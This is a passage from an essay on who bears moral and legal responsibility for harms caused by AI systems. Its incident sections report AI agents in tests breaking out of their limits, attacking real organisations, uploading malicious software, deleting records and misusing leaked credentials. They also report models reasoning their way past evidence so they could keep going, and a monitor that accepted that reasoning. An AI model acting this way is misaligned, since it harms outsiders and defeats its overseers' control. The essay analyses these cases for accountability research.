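OpenAI concluded that training had rewarded its models for going beyond the limits of their tasks. It also found that its monitoring system, which was not running on this test, would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in. OpenAI writes in its blog post that some of the early signals "should have" led to an earlier response, but in its technical report that they "could have". Both phrases imply that OpenAI had some control, but only "should have" implies that it had a duty to use it.

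Wijk and colleagues agreed that the impossible tasks had contributed. Their inquiry did not cover how training produced the behaviour or whether OpenAI's safeguards were good enough. They also had to rely heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved, to read the enormous transcripts, and they could not rule out that it misled them.

Matthias's argument applies to the agents' individual acts, which nobody at OpenAI chose or could have predicted in detail, but not to the break-in as a whole. OpenAI met the control condition because it could have ended the testing in June or not resumed it in July. It probably met the foresight condition too, because some of its staff already knew that agents had escaped their limits. California, which sued OpenAI in November 2026, also alleges that the attack was foreseeable.

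The connection failed between the people who had seen the signs and those who could have acted on them. This is closer to a gap in active responsibility than in culpability, and a company can address it by deciding in advance who must report such signs and who must stop the test.

### Anthropic's four incidents

Nine days after OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reported that Claude models had gained access to three organisations' systems. In September Anthropic disclosed a fourth case, from January, which it had not discovered until August.

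In each test, Anthropic expected the model to attack a fictional target with no connection to the internet, but its testing partner had mistakenly left the connection open. Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software library, and 15 real systems installed it. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with a name like the fictional target's, downloading user data and deleting records. An unreleased research model broke into outside accounts but stopped when it recognised that they were real. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after being unable to abandon its task.

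In July, Anthropic described these as closer to operational failures, because the models had regularly written that they were in a simulation. It later withdrew that judgement. Its researchers restarted Mythos 5 at various points in the test and changed the evidence it saw. Clearer evidence that the internet was real had little effect, and the model stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic concluded that the models tended to interpret evidence in ways that justified carrying on, and to pursue their tasks even when this could cause harm. When the researchers restarted the unreleased model, it usually continued its attack, so its decision to stop may have been luck.

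Anthropic had seen milder forms of both tendencies before, but its tests before release had not shown how severe they were. It searched its training for what had caused the biased reasoning and could not find a single cause. So it had limited control over what the models had learned, but much more over where they ran. It believes that none of the incidents would have happened if the tests had been isolated as intended.

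Anthropic's false belief about the internet connection excuses the company only if it took reasonable care to check, or had good reason to trust its partner to check. Each run lasted about 10 to 34 hours, long enough for someone to notice. Under the standard that van de Poel and Sand take from Goodin, a developer must satisfy itself that the arrangements work. Anthropic seems to have failed in that duty, whether or not it deserves much blame for the results. METR has agreed to investigate the incidents independently.

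### Whether a second incident would be unforeseeable

After these disclosures, a developer of capable agents can hardly claim not to know that an agent in a test might attack outsiders. OpenAI's technical report also describes an incident before the one in July. In May, agents in an unrelated training run used other people's leaked credentials to create a repository on Hugging Face.

Isolating the tests properly would not prevent every repeat incident, because some tests need internet access. In August the UK AI Security Institute reported that Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions online during a test. The model had been given internet access intentionally, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

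Anthropic has also measured how often such behaviour recurs. In a simulated version of the Mythos 5 test, that model took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and two newer models misbehaved in such tests about 30% of the time. If each run of a real test carried a 30% chance, the chance of at least one harmful action in ten independent runs would be

1 − 0.7¹⁰ ≈ 97%

The real figure may be much lower, because the newer models took harmful actions only after stating, correctly, that their surroundings were simulated. Still, a developer with figures like these can't call the next incident unforeseeable.

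A developer may have a good reason to run a dangerous test. OpenAI found that the instructions and software around its public product made attacks on computer infrastructure more than a hundred times less likely, so a test with those protections may not show what the model can do without them. Laboratories study dangerous viruses for similar reasons, and we expect them to contain the viruses better than a hospital ward would.

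No one can predict the details of a future incident, such as which weakness the agents will find or whom they will harm. Some safeguards may also fail in surprising ways. One of Anthropic's new monitoring systems would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because it accepted the model's reasoning that the internet was simulated. But Anthropic now knows about that failure, so the same failure would be a much weaker excuse next time.

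### When AI helps to build its successor

In all these cases, people designed most or all of the training. As AI takes over more of that work, a developer may become responsible for a model whose training methods, tasks and graders came largely from an earlier model.

The share of work that AI does is a poor guide to how much control people keep. Suppose AI writes most of a company's code, and a person steers or contributes to nine in every ten changes. The tenth goes through with no human involvement, and even a person who steers a change may not examine it closely.

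Which changes people handle also matters, because a single change to a grader can affect everything the next model learns. Longo argues that meaningful control requires people to be able to understand, contest and answer for what the system does, and that having a human in the loop is not enough.

Anthropic let METR, an outside organisation, spend 11 weeks investigating how much AI is speeding up the company's research. METR estimated that Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI. It found that human researchers remained in control but saw signs that fully autonomous work would soon matter more. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reported that Sam McCandlish,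 a co-founder of Anthropic, agreed with many of METR's conclusions. He noted METR's view that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to training on its own.

Outsiders can't easily check this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. McCandlish defended the redactions by arguing that the details could help other companies go faster. That may be right, but the redactions leave the public dependent on METR's judgement about how much control remains.

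Even METR's own team had not expected a substantial acceleration, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. METR and Anthropic have also differed about when to worry. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the models Anthropic had in mid-July posed little risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already passed the company's early warning threshold for automated research.

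For now, a developer can decide whether to train a successor, how to test it and whether to release it. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI locked away the parameters of the model mainly responsible and stopped training the models derived from it. So a company can end a line of successors, provided it notices something is wrong.

Harmful habits may become harder to notice if the models also do the checking. Suppose each generation could inherit a harmful habit from the last, and the developer's tests miss it 20% of the time. If the tests of different generations fail independently, the habit has only about a 1 in 3,000 chance of getting through five generations of tests. If an earlier model designs every test and all the tests share its blind spot, the chance could stay at 20%. The monitor accepted Mythos 5's reasoning, which suggests that shared mistakes of this kind are a realistic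 worry.

A developer's control over later models may therefore depend on which checks it keeps independent of earlier models. If it hands those checks over knowing that it will be less able to find out what its models have learned, it can't later use that inability as an excuse, just as the driver with epilepsy can't use his seizure as one.

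## Later users and rival developers

A developer can also defend itself by pointing to other people's choices. A later user may have caused the harm deliberately, or a rival might have built much the same model if the developer had not.

### When a later user breaks the chain

H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré set out the classic version of the first defence in their 1959 book *Causation in the Law*. They thought that we normally stop tracing a harm backwards when we reach a free, deliberate and informed act, which lawyers call a *novus actus interveniens*, or new intervening act. In their example, a man throws a lighted cigarette into some bracken. If an ordinary breeze spreads the flames, he has caused the forest fire that follows. But if the flames are dying down and a stranger deliberately pours petrol on them, the stranger has caused the fire.

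Hart and Honoré based this rule on common sense, which they seem to have described correctly. Summers finds in *Commonsense Causation in the Law* that psychologists' experiments support Hart and Honoré's view that people pick out abnormal events and human choices as causes. British judges have applied the rule strictly in some criminal cases. Simon Kennedy prepared a syringe of heroin for another man, who injected himself and died. In 2007 the House of Lords quashed Kennedy's manslaughter conviction because the dead man was an adult who had made his own decision.

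The rule does little to excuse the developer whose agent wrote the faulty water software. The plants that copied the software and the engineers who built on it acted freely, but they didn't know about the fault, so their acts were not informed. If one of those engineers had found the fault and kept quiet to save money, the developer would have a better case.

MacAskill and Mogensen reject the rule altogether, because it would block their argument that everyday actions do countless distant harms. They concede that it can be misleading to say that Charles Manson killed the people his followers murdered, since it suggests that he held the knife. But we readily say that Stalin killed millions, although he acted through other people. They conclude that the awkwardness is a matter of wording and has no moral importance. In their main example, a brutal dictator wants to buy weapons from you, and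 you know that he will use them to murder civilians. His choice to murder is free and informed, but you should still refuse to sell.

These examples show that someone else's free act doesn't always excuse you, though it sometimes can. Stalin gave orders, and the arms trader has every reason to expect a massacre because he knows who the customer is and what the weapons are for. A shopkeeper who sells a kitchen knife to an ordinary-looking stranger is not to blame if the stranger stabs someone with it, because the shopkeeper had no particular reason to expect a stabbing.

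### Misuse a developer has reason to expect

Courts make a similar exception. In *Stansbie v Troman* (1948), a decorator working alone in a house went out for wallpaper and left the front door unlocked, and a thief stole some jewellery. The thief acted freely, but the decorator still had to pay because the reason for locking the door was to keep thieves out. In 1970 the House of Lords considered a claim against the Home Office after young offenders escaped from their guards and damaged a yacht. Lord Reid said that someone else's act breaks the chain of causation unless it was at least very likely to happen.

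"Very likely" is hard to apply to a general-purpose model. Any one user is very unlikely to commit a serious crime with it, but if one in a million would, a model with a billion users has about a thousand such users. The developer makes one decision about what the model will do for all users, so it seems fairer to consider the whole group.

*Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which describes the character Anthropic wants its Claude models to have, gives similar advice. It asks Claude to imagine a thousand different people sending the same message and to choose the best policy for all of them. Claude should refuse some tasks even if only one person in a million would use the answer to hurt others, but it can help with others even if most of the people asking mean harm, because they could do little damage. The document also treats harm that a user does with Claude's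 help as less serious than harm Claude does directly. In its example, a locksmith who teaches a lockpicking class to a future burglar is less culpable than one who breaks into a house himself, though the teacher may still have done wrong. This rule is more moderate than Hart and Honoré's, since the later act reduces responsibility without removing it.

Expecting some misuse can't be enough to make a developer blameworthy, or every manufacturer of kitchen knives would be to blame for stabbings. But a knife can hurt only a few people at a time, and its manufacturer can't design it to cut food but not people. AI developers can train a model to refuse some requests and can check who is asking before allowing others. The harm may also have no known limit if a model gives someone essential help with a virus. A developer that left out a cheap safeguard in such a case could not excuse itself by blaming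 the user.

Open-weight models make the question harder because a user can alter the model before using it. The French developer Mistral relied on this when it complained that a report on AI safety penalised open-source companies. In a statement quoted in Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026), it said of its models that its customers "decide how they're fine-tuned and deployed". This is a reasonable point about a bank that adapts a model to its own needs and adds its own controls, but it is less convincing about a stranger who downloads the model to remove the controls.

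When a stranger misuses a published model, the act is free, deliberate and informed, so Hart and Honoré would normally trace the harm no further back than the stranger. But the developer had good reason to expect such misuse. In 2023 Pranav Gade and colleagues removed the safety training from one of Meta's Llama 2 models for less than $200, and the model kept its general abilities. Since a developer cannot recall published weights, it ought to find out before publishing what the model can do without safeguards. If the model can do nothing very dangerous, the developer has a good defence against blame for most later misuse. It also has a good defence if the user added the dangerous ability, for example by training the model on confidential laboratory records.

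Under guidelines the European Commission published in July 2025, a person who modifies a general-purpose AI model normally counts as the provider of the new version only if the modification took more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. Removing a model's safeguards takes far less computing power than that, so a person who removes them would not normally count as the provider.

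### "If I don't, someone else will"

The arms trader could also defend the sale by arguing that the dictator would otherwise buy the same weapons from a less scrupulous competitor, and the same people would die. MacAskill and Mogensen think the trader should still refuse to sell, because a trader who refuses plays no active part in the killing.

The philosopher Jonathan Glover examined this excuse in his 1975 paper *It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It*. In one of his examples, a scientist takes a job developing chemical and biological weapons and says that somebody else would have taken it otherwise. Glover judged acts mainly by their consequences, so he could not dismiss this argument. But he thought people who make it often overlook some consequences. If the scientist refuses, a colleague may find it easier to refuse too, and if he accepts, the work may seem more respectable.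 Glover also considered a principle he took from the novelist Aleksandr Solzhenitsyn, that a lie may come into the world but "not through me". He was wary of it because it can put a person's own virtue ahead of what happens to everybody else.

People sometimes confuse this excuse with the claim that their own contribution is too small to matter, which is the subject of Glover's best-known example. A hundred bandits raid a village where a hundred people are about to eat lunch, each from a bowl of a hundred beans. Each bandit takes one bean from every bowl. No villager could notice what any single bandit took, yet all the lunches are gone. Glover answers that each bandit did a hundredth of the harm to each of a hundred people, which adds up to the loss of one whole lunch.

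That calculation works because a bandit who stays at home leaves a hundred beans behind. It works less well if another bandit would have come instead. Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984) offers an answer that covers both cases. He imagines a thousand torturers, each of whom presses a button that increases the pain of each of a thousand victims by an amount too small to feel. Parfit argues that an act can be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together harm people, even if it harms nobody by itself. He says the same about two people who shoot and kill a man at the same moment, where neither shot made a difference because the other would have killed him anyway.

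Suppose five labs could each build a dangerous model, and if any one of them withdrew, the others would still build it. Each lab can truthfully say that its own withdrawal would change nothing, even though all five withdrawing would change something. On Parfit's view, a lab that knowingly takes part can therefore be acting wrongly. This is a good reply to a lab whose only excuse is that its rivals would build the model anyway. It is less clear what a lab should do if it can't persuade the other four to stop but could make them more careful by joining them.

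Bernard Williams described a similar choice in 1973. George, an unemployed chemist with a family to support, opposes chemical and biological weapons. An older colleague can get him a job in a weapons laboratory and tells him that if he refuses, it will go to a man who would pursue the research with much more enthusiasm. Someone who considers only consequences will probably tell George to accept. Williams thought this gave too little weight to George's convictions. The leading AI developers who argue this way usually resemble George more than Glover's scientist, because they claim the world is safer with them in the field.

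### An estimate the lab makes about itself

Suppose that the chance of an AI catastrophe is 10% if a certain lab abstains. If it joins and its example makes the other labs safer, the chance falls to 9%. If its joining speeds up the race instead, the chance rises to 12%. Let q be the probability that joining speeds up the race. The overall chance of catastrophe if the lab joins is then

9(1 − q) + 12q = 9 + 3q per cent

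Joining reduces the risk only if q is below one third. The risk is 9.6% if q is 20% and 10.5% if q is 50%. If the catastrophe would kill all eight billion people alive, this disagreement of 0.9 percentage points amounts to 72 million expected deaths.

The whole defence depends on q, which the lab has to estimate about itself. Its founders have to judge how much others will imitate them and how much others will hurry because of them, when they stand to gain money and influence by going ahead. They will never find out whether they were right, since nobody can observe the world in which they abstained.

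Honest founders can go wrong too. Suppose that q is really 50%, so nobody should join, and that ten groups of people each consider starting a lab. If each group independently has a 10% chance of wrongly putting q below one third, the chance that at least one lab starts is

1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 65%

Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg call this the unilateralist's curse. When any one group can act alone, the group that acts is likely to be one that was too optimistic. The 10% also depends on what the other labs do, and some of them may have joined after making the same calculation.

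A lab that correctly estimates that its participation lowers the total risk may be justified in building AI, but not in building it carelessly. Suppose that the lab's example reduces the danger from its rivals from 10% to 6%, while its own models add 3%. The total falls to 9%, so the lab was right to join. If one of its models then causes the catastrophe because the lab skipped a test, the lab can't excuse itself by saying that the total risk was lower.

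### Anthropic's reasons and its critics

Anthropic calls its strategy "a calculated bet". If powerful AI is coming regardless, Askell and colleagues write, it is better to have safety-focused developers at the frontier than to leave it to others. They add that a wiser and better coordinated civilisation would probably develop AI with more caution and less commercial pressure, but that Anthropic takes "full responsibility for our actions regardless". The company thus uses competition to explain its choices without claiming that it excuses them. This is more candid than most corporate statements, though it leaves open what Anthropic would owe to anyone its models harmed.

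Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, defends the bet at more length in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). He claims that a company that builds AI carefully can make the overall risk lower than if it didn't exist. His main evidence is that when someone joins Anthropic because of one of its safety practices, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why, and he reports that those companies soon become much more interested in the practice. He calls this a "Race to the Top". He also admits that it works better for the leading company, and that being ahead "accelerates the field".

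In the worked example, the recruitment story supports the 9% and the admission supports the 12%. Amodei thinks Anthropic's record shows that the strategy has worked, but he gives no figures for either effect. METR found that Anthropic has been improving its models almost twice as fast as before, but that finding doesn't show whether rivals sped up in response. In his reply, *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Zvi Mowshowitz argues that Anthropic leads other companies both to copy its safety practices and to race towards superintelligence. He considers this a poor trade-off because he thinks even Anthropic's practices are badly inadequate. Amodei accepts that a company can have some of this good influence without being in the lead, which weakens the case for leading.

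On November 18, 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety, an American research organisation, published a statement against the company. The statement says Anthropic warns that self-improving AI could escape human control "yet races to build it first", as quoted in The National's *Anthropic IPO not worth 'risking lives of loved ones', petitioners say* (2026). The signatories included the computer scientist Judea Pearl, the Nobel laureates Oliver Hart and Sheldon Glashow, and supporters of faster AI development.

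The statement doesn't estimate whether the world would be safer without Anthropic, so it can't directly refute the company's argument. Its charge of broken promises is more damaging. Exame's *'A Anthropic não é uma empresa de IA segura'* (2026) reports that Anthropic's 2023 safety policy could have required it to pause even if competitors continued. Anthropic removed that commitment in February 2026. A promise to stop at a certain point gives outsiders some protection if the company has misjudged its own influence. Without one, they have to rely much more on the company's judgement. Mint's *Anthropic is not a safe AI company?* reports that Anthropic has sold shares worth $81.3 billion, which gives it more reason to reach a convenient answer.

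China is the rival developers mention most often. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Amodei argues that if American companies don't build advanced AI, authoritarian governments may end up controlling it. But Chinese labs' speed depends partly on American labs. In *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?*, ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese labs are six or seven months behind and would be 13 or 14 months behind if they couldn't learn from American models and methods. If that is roughly right, an American slowdown would slow Chinese labs too, though ChinaTalk still expects limits on computing power to reduce the United States' lead. Glover thought people leave out this sort of consequence when they say someone else will do it anyway.

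### The atomic scientists

Scientists used the same argument about the atomic bomb. In August 1939 Albert Einstein signed a letter, drafted mainly by the physicist Leo Szilard, warning President Roosevelt that Germany might be working towards such a weapon. Many scientists later joined the American project because they feared that Hitler would get the bomb first. Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist, hated the idea of building it but thought that only an Allied bomb could deter a German one.

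Late in 1944 the physicist Joseph Rotblat learned that the Germans had given up their bomb project, and he left the Manhattan Project. Hardly anyone else did. Germany surrendered in May 1945, and the scientists tested the first bomb in July. Rotblat recalled in 1985 that his colleagues most often said they stayed because they were curious whether the bomb would work. Others thought it would save American lives in the war with Japan, and some worried about their careers.

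AI developers have a stronger case in one respect, because their rivals plainly exist. But the atomic scientists feared something that intelligence officers could investigate, and Rotblat could tell when his reason for taking part no longer applied. It is much harder to say what would show an AI developer the same thing. Amodei says that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely, but he doesn't specify what would persuade it. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian describes asking people in Washington how large an American lead over China would be enough, and getting no clear answer from anyone.

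### Shared limits

If every lab is hurrying because of the others, they could agree to slow down together. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published in late November 2026, the company's leaders, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, propose limits on how far AI may exceed human intelligence. A developer would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each limit, and the limits could rise as safety methods improve. They want common standards so that careful companies don't lose ground to careless ones. They write that OpenAI paused the training of its most capable models in September "at a real competitive cost", so it was able to stop despite the competition.

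Altman and Brockman propose basing the limits mainly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text after the first stage of its training. Lower scores are better. OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* gives logarithmic scores of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and below 0.8 for its latest models. OpenAI hopes that this single number will remain informative as other tests become too easy.

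Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, welcomed the idea of shared measures in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) and published Anthropic's own scores. But he objects that perplexity doesn't capture what a model later learns through reinforcement learning. IT之家, a Chinese news site, reports his figures for two OpenAI models in *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*. GPT-4.5 had a perplexity score of 0.876 and o3 had 0.902, yet o3 did much better on a combined index of abilities, scoring 149 to GPT-4.5's 137. A limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed the more capable o3. Kaplan also warns that companies could manipulate the measure, or respond to the limit by relying more on reinforcement learning, which can teach models to cheat. He would combine several measures, including tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, and would have outside auditors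 work inside the companies.

The two companies disagree about how to measure progress but agree that developers should limit it. Amodei points out that some agreements between competitors would be legally difficult without government support, so the companies may not be able to make one alone. They can still publish the terms they would accept and ask governments to permit an agreement. A developer that says it would slow down if its rivals did has a duty to help bring that about. If its rivals agree to a workable limit and it refuses, it can no longer use them as an excuse.

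## Dividing responsibility among many contributors

An AI system usually has many contributors, and each may have done so little towards a harm that nobody seems responsible for all of it. Even if each contributor accepts some responsibility and none blames a later user or a rival, their shares may still look too small for the harm.

### Many hands

The political theorist Dennis Thompson named the problem of many hands in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (1980). He was writing about government policies, to which many officials contribute. People usually dealt with the problem by blaming whoever was at the top of the hierarchy, or the organisation as a whole. Thompson thought both responses distorted the idea of responsibility. He preferred to ask whether each official helped to cause the result, and whether she acted in ignorance or under compulsion.

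Helen Nissenbaum extended the problem of many hands to computers in 1996 and found it at four levels. No single person at a software company makes all the decisions, separate teams write separate parts of a program, the program depends on other programs, and all of them run on hardware that may be faulty too. She returned to the problem with Cooper, Laufer and colleagues in *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (2022). Machine learning adds the people who choose the data, train the model and monitor it afterwards. They often start from a general-purpose model that another company has trained, which is itself the work of many hands. Cooper and colleagues still think that tracing a harm through all this is a solvable technical problem.

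The faulty water software might have had at least six contributors. A data supplier sold the developer old control programs, which the developer used to train the agent. A toolmaker provided the simulator in which the agent tested its code. The deployer set the agent to work on a tight schedule. A second AI agent reviewed the code and approved it, and an engineer at the plant read the review and installed the software. Each of them could have expected one of the others to catch the fault.

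The engineer may have had no way to know about the risk. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) gives three possible reasons. A supplier may keep what it knows confidential, it may not realise that it has created a risk, or the risk may appear only when several companies' products work together. Suppose the old programs misbehave only during a drought, and the simulator has no droughts. Neither product is dangerous alone, so each supplier can say its own part was fine. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026) warns, citing research based on interviews with engineers, that people take responsibility for the components they control and may ignore harm elsewhere in the chain.

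AI agents can also multiply the number of contributors, whether or not an agent could ever bear responsibility itself. A company can add another agent to a project far more cheaply than another engineer. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) points out that a group of agents can together produce a result that is hard to trace to any one of them.

*Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (2025) warns that all this could create a "nobody's fault" environment, but one of the cases it mentions is fairly encouraging. In January 2024, thousands of New Hampshire voters received a call in which an AI imitation of President Biden's voice urged them not to vote in the primary. A political consultant had paid a magician to make the recording with a commercial voice-cloning service, and Lingo Telecom had put the calls on the telephone network. The Federal Communications Commission fined the consultant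 $6 million, and Lingo paid $1 million because it had vouched for the caller's number without checking it properly. It helped that investigators had traced the calls within weeks and that Lingo had failed to perform a specific duty. People investigating the water software thirty years later might have neither advantage.

*Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* suggests that each company's responsibility should depend on what it contributed, knew, controlled and could have prevented. This is sensible, but the resulting shares may not cover the whole harm. In *Designing Responsibility* (2017), Thompson argues that after an oil spill or a financial crisis, we can blame each person as much as they deserve and still find that the damage exceeds the sum of what they all did. In *The Problem of Many Hands* (2011), Van de Poel, Nihlén Fahlquist and colleagues define the problem as this kind of gap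 in the distribution of responsibility, using climate change as their example.

### The accountability theorem

Tibebu and Shemtaga (2026), in *The Accountability Horizon*, offer a proof that such a gap is unavoidable when people work closely with sufficiently autonomous AI agents. They start from four conditions that they think any legitimate division of responsibility must meet. Let ρᵢ be participant i's share of the responsibility for some type of outcome:

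1. Attributability: only participants who made a causal difference can have a share. If ρᵢ > 0, then CEᵢ > 0, where CEᵢ is how much i's action changed the probability of the outcome.
2. Foreseeability: nobody's share can exceed her foresight, so ρᵢ ≤ κᵢ. Here κᵢ is the probability of the outcome, given what i did and what i knew at the time.
3. Non-vacuity: at least one participant has a share that isn't trivial, so ρᵢ ≥ τ for someone, where τ is a minimum above zero.
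4. Completeness: the shares add up to the whole, so Σρᵢ = 1.

The theorem concerns loops that contain at least one person and one AI agent. In one of Tibebu and Shemtaga's examples, a diagnostic model informs a treatment model, which advises a doctor, whose findings go back to the diagnostic model. Some outcomes depend only on how the members of the loop react to one another, and under the first condition, nobody outside the loop can have a share of the responsibility for these outcomes.

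Tibebu and Shemtaga then multiply two measures of an AI agent's autonomy. The first is how often it acts outside what its human supervisor would approve, and the second is how independent its beliefs are of the supervisor's. The treatment model scores 0.25 on the first and 0.70 on the second, which gives 0.175. They interpret the product as the part of the agent's behaviour that nobody else can predict. They argue that if Λ is the lowest such product among the AI agents in the loop, no member's foresight of the outcome can be greater than 1 − Λ. The limit applies to the AI agents too, because each has to predict how the others will react.

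In a loop of n members, the second condition therefore limits the total responsibility to

Σρᵢ ≤ n(1 − Λ)

The fourth condition requires the total to be 1. Both can be true only if n(1 − Λ) is at least 1, which means that

Λ ≤ 1 − 1/n

Above this threshold, which Tibebu and Shemtaga call the accountability horizon, no division of responsibility meets all four conditions. The threshold is 0.5 for a loop of two members, about 0.667 for three and 0.9 for ten. If a system contains several loops, the threshold for the smallest one applies.

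Their main example is a trading firm where ten people work with eight AI agents. The smallest loop has three members and Λ is 0.621, so the total can be as high as

3 × (1 − 0.621) = 1.137

This is just enough to divide the responsibility completely. If the agents become more autonomous and Λ rises to 0.70, the limit falls to 3 × 0.30 = 0.90, and a tenth of the responsibility is left unassigned.

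According to Tibebu and Shemtaga, a firm in this position has three options: make its agents less autonomous, leave part of the responsibility unassigned, or assign it to someone who did not cause the outcome or could not have foreseen it. They also consider requiring a bearer for only part of the responsibility. If half is enough, the threshold for a loop of three rises from 0.667 to about 0.833.

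They add that transparency and audits cannot solve the problem while the agents' autonomy stays the same. But a tool that shows the supervisor what an agent believes would reduce the agent's autonomy as the theorem measures it, and could bring the firm back below the threshold.

Tibebu and Shemtaga also simulated 3,000 randomly generated groups, and every result agreed with the theorem. They acknowledge that this checks only whether the model is internally consistent. It provides no evidence about real systems. The trading firm's figures are also hypothetical.

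### Foresight as a limit on blame

The conditions conflict whenever the participants' foresight adds up to less than 1, even without AI or a loop. Suppose four chemical companies sell a new refrigerant, and each could have foreseen a 5% chance that it would damage the atmosphere. Their shares of responsibility can total at most 0.20, which leaves 0.80 unassigned. *Tax Justice Beyond National Borders* describes a similar "responsibility shortfall" for inequality, where the responsibilities of individuals don't cover the overall harm.

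The theorem therefore applies to the long-range effects of any technology. People can't foresee what will happen over thirty years, partly because an agent is autonomous and partly because thirty years is a long time. The makers of CFCs faced the second problem as much as AI developers will.

The conflict can arise even with one person. If a drunk driver had a 1% chance of killing someone on the way home and did kill someone, the second condition would give him at most 1% of the responsibility for the death. If nobody else did anything wrong, the other 99% would belong to no one, which is hard to believe. Foresight usually works more like a threshold. Once a person can foresee a risk serious enough to give her a strong reason not to act, she can be fully to blame for acting anyway.

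Tibebu and Shemtaga defend the second condition by appealing to the principle that "ought implies can" and to the legal idea of proportional causation. That principle means nobody has a duty they can't perform, which doesn't imply that blame should rise and fall with the probability of harm. A court that uses proportional causation asks, after someone has fallen ill, how likely it is that the defendant's act was the cause, not how likely the illness seemed beforehand.

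The limit of 1 − Λ on foresight is also doubtful when the outcome is a broad kind of harm. Suppose an AI agent chooses, for reasons nobody else can discover, among ten trades that will all lose money. No one can predict which trade it will make, but anyone who has seen the list can be sure of a loss.

Tibebu and Shemtaga claim as well that a legitimate division always exists below the threshold. Their proof gives each participant a share in proportion to her foresight,

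ρᵢ = κᵢ / Σκ

which keeps everyone within the second condition only if the foresight of all the participants adds up to at least 1. Tibebu and Shemtaga assume that it does. They base this on a legal test under which a cause is a necessary element of some set of conditions sufficient for the harm. That test can show that each participant was a cause, but it can't show how much any of them foresaw.

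In the medical example, the ceiling n(1 − Λ) is 3 × 0.825 = 2.475, well above 1, but the actual total can be much lower. If the doctor and the two models each had foresight of 0.1, the total would be 0.3, and no one would bear the remaining 0.7 of the responsibility, even though the system is far below the threshold. For the same reason, a firm can't solve the problem by making the loop longer. A fourth member would raise the trading firm's ceiling from 0.90 to 1.20 without improving anyone's foresight.

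### Whether the shares must add up to one

The fourth condition seems mistaken in treating responsibility as a fixed amount, so that each person's share shrinks as more people contribute. The philosopher Michael Zimmerman rejected this view in 1985. *Responsibility as an Obstacle to Good Policy* describes someone who knows that his enemy is a recovering alcoholic and arranges for him to be somewhere he will find it hard not to drink. The schemer is responsible for some of the resulting harm, but this doesn't make the drinker any less responsible for it. People still tend to blame one person less once they have found another to blame, which may be why companies are so keen to point to one another.

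Even a precise measure of responsibility need not add up to 1. Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame* (2004), set a person's degree of responsibility for an outcome at

1 / (N + 1)

where N is the smallest number of other changes that would have made her own act decisive. If a candidate wins by 11 votes to 0, five other people would have to change sides before any one vote mattered, so each voter's degree of responsibility is 1/6 and the total is about 1.8. If the candidate wins by 6 votes to 5, every vote for the winner was decisive, and the total is 6.

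Suppose that five people checked the water software's code, all of them missed the fault, and any one of them could have stopped the release by noticing it. Under this measure, each checker's degree of responsibility is 1, however many others checked the code, because each check was decisive.

Chockler and Halpern account for foresight with a separate measure, degree of blame. In their example, ten marksmen shoot a prisoner. Only one rifle has live bullets, and none of the marksmen knows which. The one with live bullets has a degree of responsibility of 1 and the others have 0, but all ten have a degree of blame of 1/10, because blame depends on what each could expect when he fired. A tenth seems very little for someone who knowingly joins a firing squad, but Chockler and Halpern don't offer these numbers as a full account of moral blame, since they leave out intentions and the alternatives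 a person had.

Damages do have a fixed total, because the town should not collect more than it lost. But the law doesn't always divide the duty to pay them. Under joint and several liability, if several defendants have caused a single harm that a court can't divide, the victim can collect the full amount from any of them. Whoever pays can then try to recover part of it from the others. Suppose a court awards the town $100 million and finds the developer 60% at fault, the data supplier 30% and the deployer 10%. If the first two have gone bankrupt, the deployer has to pay the full $100 million.

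Tibebu and Shemtaga cite this rule as evidence that the law is meant to assign all responsibility to someone. That is true, but the law does this by making each defendant liable for the whole, so three defendants' liabilities add up to three times the whole. The rule therefore supports the aim behind the fourth condition but contradicts the equation.

Joint and several liability can make a deployer that was only 10% at fault pay for all of the harm, and many American states have restricted it because that is harsh on the deployer. But if the deployer pays only its own share and the other contributors can't pay theirs, the people harmed bear the other 90%, even though they weren't at fault.

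British courts and Parliament had to make this choice about mesothelioma, a cancer that is caused by asbestos and takes decades to appear. A worker who breathed asbestos in several jobs usually can't show which employer's dust made him ill. In *Fairchild v Glenhaven* (2002), the House of Lords allowed such workers to claim from any employer that had negligently exposed them. Four years later, in *Barker v Corus*, it limited each employer's liability to its share of the exposure, so workers lost part of their compensation if a former employer had gone out of business. Parliament restored full liability for mesothelioma within three months. The residents of the poisoned town could be in much the same position, with some of the companies gone and no way to tell whose contribution mattered most.

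### Holding the group responsible

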